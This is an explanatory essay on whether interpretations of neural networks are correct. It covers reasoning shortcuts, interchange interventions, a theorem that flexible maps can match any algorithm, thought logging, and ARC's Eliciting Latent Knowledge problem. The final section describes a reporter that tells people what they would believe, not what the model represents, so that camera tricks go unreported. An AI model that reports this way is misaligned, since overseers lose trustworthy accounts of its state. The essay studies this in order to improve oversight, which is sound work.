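When no phrase describes a feature well, researchers could teach it by example, as in the chess study. They could show people passages in which the feature is strongly active and others in which it is not, then ask them to sort new passages. If people sorted these correctly but couldn't explain how, the feature would probably track something they could recognise but had no word for. If they failed, the feature might still track something real that readers don't notice, just as people who saw only cats in the altered photographs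 missed something real.

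## Testing whether an assigned interpretation is the right one

Even when an interpretation fits a network perfectly, it may be wrong, since a different one might fit just as well.

### Every sum right and every digit wrong

Suppose a neural network reads two handwritten digits and gives a number for each, and an ordinary program adds the numbers. In training, the network gets feedback only on the sum. The left digit is always 0 or 2, and the right digit is always 1 or 3. The network may learn to read the digits correctly, but it may also learn to swap 0 with 1 and 2 with 3:

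| Digits shown | Correct reading | Swapped reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 3 | 0 + 3 | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 + 1 | 3 + 0 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 + 3 | 3 + 2 | 5 |

More training on these pairs wouldn't help, because the swapped reading always gives the right sums. It is the only wrong reading that does, provided the network reads each digit in one fixed way. If the network reads 0 as a, the sums force it to read 1 as 1 − a, 2 as 2 + a and 3 as 3 − a. No digit is negative, so a must be 0, which is the correct reading, or 1, which is the swap. Adding one new pair, two 0s with the sum 0, rules out the swap, which would give 1 + 1 = 2.

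In the swapped network, a declarative and a procedural account of the same state disagree. Pictures of 0 cause the state, but the adding program uses it as a 1. Training rewarded only the sum, so it didn't push the network to make the two accounts consistent.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gives correct answers that follow its rules but its internal concepts don't stand for what their names suggest. Their overview covers systems that combine a trained network with fixed rules, such as a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop the car correctly, even if its training covers every combination of lights and pedestrians. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency,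 the ambulance would drive on with pedestrians in the road.

Marconato and colleagues count the possible shortcuts in a task by checking every way of misreading the concepts against the training answers. Suppose the task is to say whether two bits differ. Each of the four pairs of bits has the same answer as one other pair. A network that reads both bits together can read each pair correctly or as the other pair with the same answer, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings, 15 of them shortcuts. If it has to read the bits separately and by the same method, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. For sums, separate reading leaves no shortcuts if the training data include every pair of digits. The overview also gives conditions under which, if the count is zero, any network that predicts the answers as well as possible must read the concepts correctly.

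### Renaming the concepts afterwards

An interpreter might try to repair a shortcut by showing the trained network some labelled digits and renaming its states to match. This would work for the swapped network, because each of its states corresponds to exactly one digit. According to Marconato and colleagues, it works in general only if the network's concepts differ from the true ones by no more than their order and a reversible relabelling of each one.

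Renaming states fails when the network has merged two concepts. Suppose the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 and still get both sums right, since 5 + 4 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Its state "4" then occurs for both 2s and 5s, so renaming that state either "2" or "5" would misdescribe the other digit. The label "2 or 5" would be accurate, but no label can recover the distinction between the two digits.

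Training the network to also redraw each picture from the digit it assigned catches merged states but not swaps. A network that merges 2 and 5 does badly because it has to redraw both from the same state, while a network that swaps digits does as well as a correct one. Researchers can also train several networks on the same task and compare them. If the networks assign digits differently, at least one has learned a shortcut, but if they agree, they may all have learned the same shortcut.

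The overview describes a method that gives the network at least one labelled example of each concept and makes it classify new pictures by their similarity to the examples. If the concepts form separate clusters in the network's activations, this reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labelling everything would. A little evidence from outside the task can therefore settle what many states stand for. However, in the experiments the overview summarises, neither full labelling nor this method prevented all shortcuts in the driving task, where the pictures are more complicated than single digits.

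### Exchanging parts between two runs

We misinterpreted the swapped network because we looked only at its answers. Researchers often use causal abstraction to study how a network reaches its answers. On this theory, a network carries out an algorithm if we can translate its activations into the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the variables.

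The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose the proposed algorithm reads the left digit, reads the right digit and adds them. A researcher runs the network on 0 and 1, and again on 2 and 3. She then copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds the left digit from the second run into the same place in the first run. The algorithm would now add 2 and 1, so the network should answer 3. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

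The swapped network passes this test too. After the exchange, its state for 2 counts as 3 and its state for 1 counts as 0, so it answers 3. It will also pass every other exchange between two left digits or two right digits. These tests are good evidence that the network handles the digits separately and then adds, but they don't show which digit a state stands for. To expose the swap, the researcher would have to move a state from one side to the other. If she shows the network two 0s and copies the left state into the right-hand place, it answers 2 instead of 0.

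The researcher also has to know which part of the activations holds the left digit. Since a variable may be spread over many neurons, she first translates the activations into new coordinates and assigns some of these coordinates to each variable. She makes the exchange in the new coordinates, translates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The translation, called an alignment map, has to be reversible, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated it can be.

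A complicated map can make the test worthless. Imagine a network that has only memorised the four pairs. It turns each pair into an arbitrary point, and a later layer has a stored answer for each point:

| Digits shown | Activation | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| 2 and 1 | (5, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 4) | (2, 3) |

The researcher's map gives each digit its own coordinate, although the network has no separate states for the two digits. Replacing the 0 in (0, 1) with the 2 from the last row gives (2, 1), which translates back to (5, 2), for which the network has stored the answer 3. Every exchange succeeds because the map separates the digits. A map that could only rotate and shift the points would have failed, because the four points would already have to form a rectangle, and they don't.

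### Matching a network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If the map can be any reversible function at each layer, then every algorithm that gives the right answers to a task matches every network that solves the task. The theorem covers exchanges of values that actual inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers normally use, and it rests on five assumptions:

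| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are | The map can treat each input as a separate case |
| Different inputs have different activations in every layer | The map can tell which input the network received |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | After an exchange, the map can produce whatever answer the algorithm gives |
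| The network has enough neurons, in the right order, with one to spare in each layer | Each variable gets a place of its own, and the spare neurons keep the remaining information |
| The network solves the task | Network and algorithm agree before any exchange |

The third assumption matters for less natural algorithms. For example, an algorithm could add two digits by doubling the left digit and then adding the right digit minus the left. Suppose we combine a left digit of 2 from one run with a difference of 3 from another. The algorithm then outputs 7, which is not the sum of any of the four pairs. The map must therefore produce activations that make the network output 7, even though the network never produces those activations by itself.

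Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer before training if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. The evidence about them comes from experiments in which the researchers trained three kinds of map to make networks match an algorithm. The simplest map only selects neurons. A linear map can also rotate the activations. The most powerful is a reversible neural network, whose size the researchers varied.

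In one task, the input consists of four short lists of numbers, and the network must say whether the first two lists are equal exactly when the last two are. One possible algorithm compares the lists within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted a trained network much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps the fit was almost perfect in every layer, so the poor linear fit does not show that the two comparisons were no longer separate by the third layer. Even an untrained network matched the algorithm in over 80% of exchanges.

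The other experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with nonlinear maps the algorithm could be made to fit every model. Before training, it fit models of every size perfectly, and it fit the two smaller ones less well after training.

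An untrained model can't be using the order of the names to choose an answer, so the map must supply that step. Every exchange passes through the map, which can learn to detect the order from the activations and to write in activations that lead to the right name. A perfect score therefore shows that the map and the network can do the task together.

### Newman's objection and Putnam's rock

Newman's objection, that a match in structure is trivial if we are free to choose the relations, applies to networks and algorithms too. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, carries out every program of a certain simple kind. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different condition each minute. If we let A mean the rock's condition in the first or third minute, and B its condition in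 the second or fourth, the rock has gone through A, B, A and B.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that an object carries out a program only if it would also have done the right thing in circumstances that didn't arise. The rock's labels cover only what happened, so they don't determine what it would have done if someone had put it in state B in the first minute. Interchange interventions do test what a network would have done in other circumstances. Sutter and colleagues' result is more troubling than Putnam's in one respect, because it shows that a match can pass such tests and still be empty.

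Their theorem is weaker in other respects. It doesn't cover a rock, which gives no answers and doesn't keep a separate record of every input. It also requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network, so the network's behaviour still limits which algorithms can be assigned to it. The theorem makes the account of the steps in between arbitrary, and an interpreter who assigns referents to internal states is usually making a claim about those steps.

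### Limits on the map

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, which are too weak to do most tasks themselves. This works for Othello-GPT: a linear map finds "mine" and "theirs" in the activations but not "black" and "white", while a sufficiently flexible map would find both and give no reason to prefer either. In the largest Pythia model, the match with a linear map improved at about the same time in training as the model's performance. An eight-layer nonlinear map fitted almost perfectly throughout, even long before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

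But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks encode information linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues cite studies of recurrent networks that store sequences in a nonlinear form, and a linear map could wrongly suggest that such a network had lost the information. Even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model itself gave the right answer. Sutter and colleagues say that their results might lead one to favour linear encoding, but that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

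Another reply is to require that the map work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, and the match was poor. In the example with four memorised points, we could fit the map to three pairs and test it on the fourth. Three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth, but if the points are arbitrary, a flexible map fitted to three of them could match the fourth only by chance.

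Success on new cases is weak evidence for an interpretation if those cases are too similar to the old ones. In the main experiments, the nonlinear maps worked on test inputs they had not been fitted to. The swapped network will also give the right sum for any new handwriting, as long as the pairs stay the same. The new cases must be ones where the rival interpretations predict different results, as they did for the two 0s.

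In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a set of rival interpretations an equivalence class when the available evidence can't separate them. They compare such interpretations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't show which one it is, but a magnet will. Similarly, a researcher can separate the tone of texts from their topic only if one sometimes changes without the other. On this view, it is better to report what all the remaining interpretations have in common than to pick one because its label is familiar.

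Interventions need the same care, because Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but singing recovers after the same region is permanently destroyed. The immediate disruption comes partly from the shock to other regions. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. In the network that reads digits, replacing the left state should change the sum but not the right state.

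The remaining reply is to prefer simple maps. As training went on in the Pythia experiments, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map does indicate something about what the network has learned. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers argued about the same trade-off in probes for years. They proposed controls for how much a probe can memorise and measures of its description length, but never agreed on one. Comparing the network with an untrained copy avoids part of the problem, because the test is only whether the trained network needs a simpler map than the copy. However, simplicity doesn't help with the swapped digits, because a rule that reads 0 as 1 is as short as one that reads 0 as 0.

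### Logging a model's beliefs and goals

Some research programmes depend on internal states having referents that people can name. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes describing AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence in a proposition like "it is hot outside". The main challenge Chalmers sets is "thought logging", or building a system that records all of a model's most relevant attitudes over time.

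Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts is not enough to tell what a model is representing. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, since a model may believe that an earthquake has happened, want one to happen, or merely suppose that one has. Most automatic labels for features, such as "legal language", don't specify a proposition.

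Any mistake in the interpretation behind a thought log will also appear in the log. A log for the car that confuses pedestrians with red lights would contain the entry "There is a red light" whenever someone stepped into the road. The car would stop, as anyone reading the log would expect, so nothing would look wrong.

An error in a system's beliefs can also be hidden by a matching error in its goals. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat represents the present temperature, say 60 degrees, and has a goal, say 70. It heats only when the first number is lower than the second. If its sensor and its dial were both five degrees too high, it would represent 65 and 75 and heat the room exactly as before. An interpreter who saw only when the heating was on could not tell the two cases apart. She would have to compare the sensor with another thermometer, which again requires evidence from outside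 the thermostat.

Philosophers have studied the human version of this task, called radical interpretation, since the 1970s. David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Lewis's version is closer to the position of someone inspecting a network, who has all its numbers. Sutter's theorem suggests that even knowing all the numbers doesn't settle the interpretation unless we limit how we may translate them.

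Davidson and Lewis both limited the acceptable interpretations with a principle of charity, which requires roughly that the interpretation make Karl's beliefs mostly reasonable. Under this principle, we would rename the swapped network's state for 0 so that it counts as a correct reading. The new name would fit the four training pairs but hide why the network fails on two 0s.

Chalmers allows a model's attitudes to differ from ours. They may be generalised attitudes, whose contents needn't have the structure of a sentence, as with a mouse's internal map of a place. A state that encodes a probability for every possible continuation of a text would probably qualify. He also thinks researchers may need to refine "belief" and "desire" or replace them with more precise categories. But a thought log still has no entry for a structure that a model uses but that stands for nothing, and an interpreter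 filling in the log will be tempted to assign it a content anyway.

### Translating a model's state or predicting a person's answer

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a problem that has the same form as the swapped digits but no similarly easy solution. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and to do this well, it presumably keeps track of where the diamond is. People want to know whether the diamond is safe, so they train a second program, called a reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state.

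They can train the reporter only on cases in which they know the answer themselves. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these. One translates what the predictor's state represents about the diamond. The other works out what a person who watched the cameras would say. They disagree only when the person would be wrong:

| Situation | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
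| The diamond is in place and the camera shows it | Safe | Safe |
| A thief has taken it and the camera shows an empty stand | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief has taken it and put a picture of it in front of the camera | Stolen | Safe |

The third row corresponds to the pair of 0s. Anyone could add the missing pair of digits, knowing that 0 + 0 is 0, but the thief has fooled the person who would have to label the third row. Researchers could stage some thefts and label them correctly. But a reporter could learn from these to simulate a person who knows about pictures in front of cameras, and it would still fail on a trick that nobody had staged.

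The replies about maps also apply to reporters. ARC considered rewarding simple reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. This might work if the predictor represents the vault much as we do. If it doesn't, translating could be more complex than simulating, particularly if the predictor already contains a model of how people interpret what they see. In that case, even a linear probe might read off what a person would say. ARC was looking for a method that would work in the worst case, and it found counterexamples to the methods it proposed.

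One of its worst cases is a predictor that describes the vault in terms very unlike ours, such as the motions of atoms, so that no single part of the predictor's state stands for the diamond. A translator would then have to identify which atoms make up the diamond and where they are. A weak reporter couldn't do this, and one powerful enough to do it might also be able to simulate a person instead.
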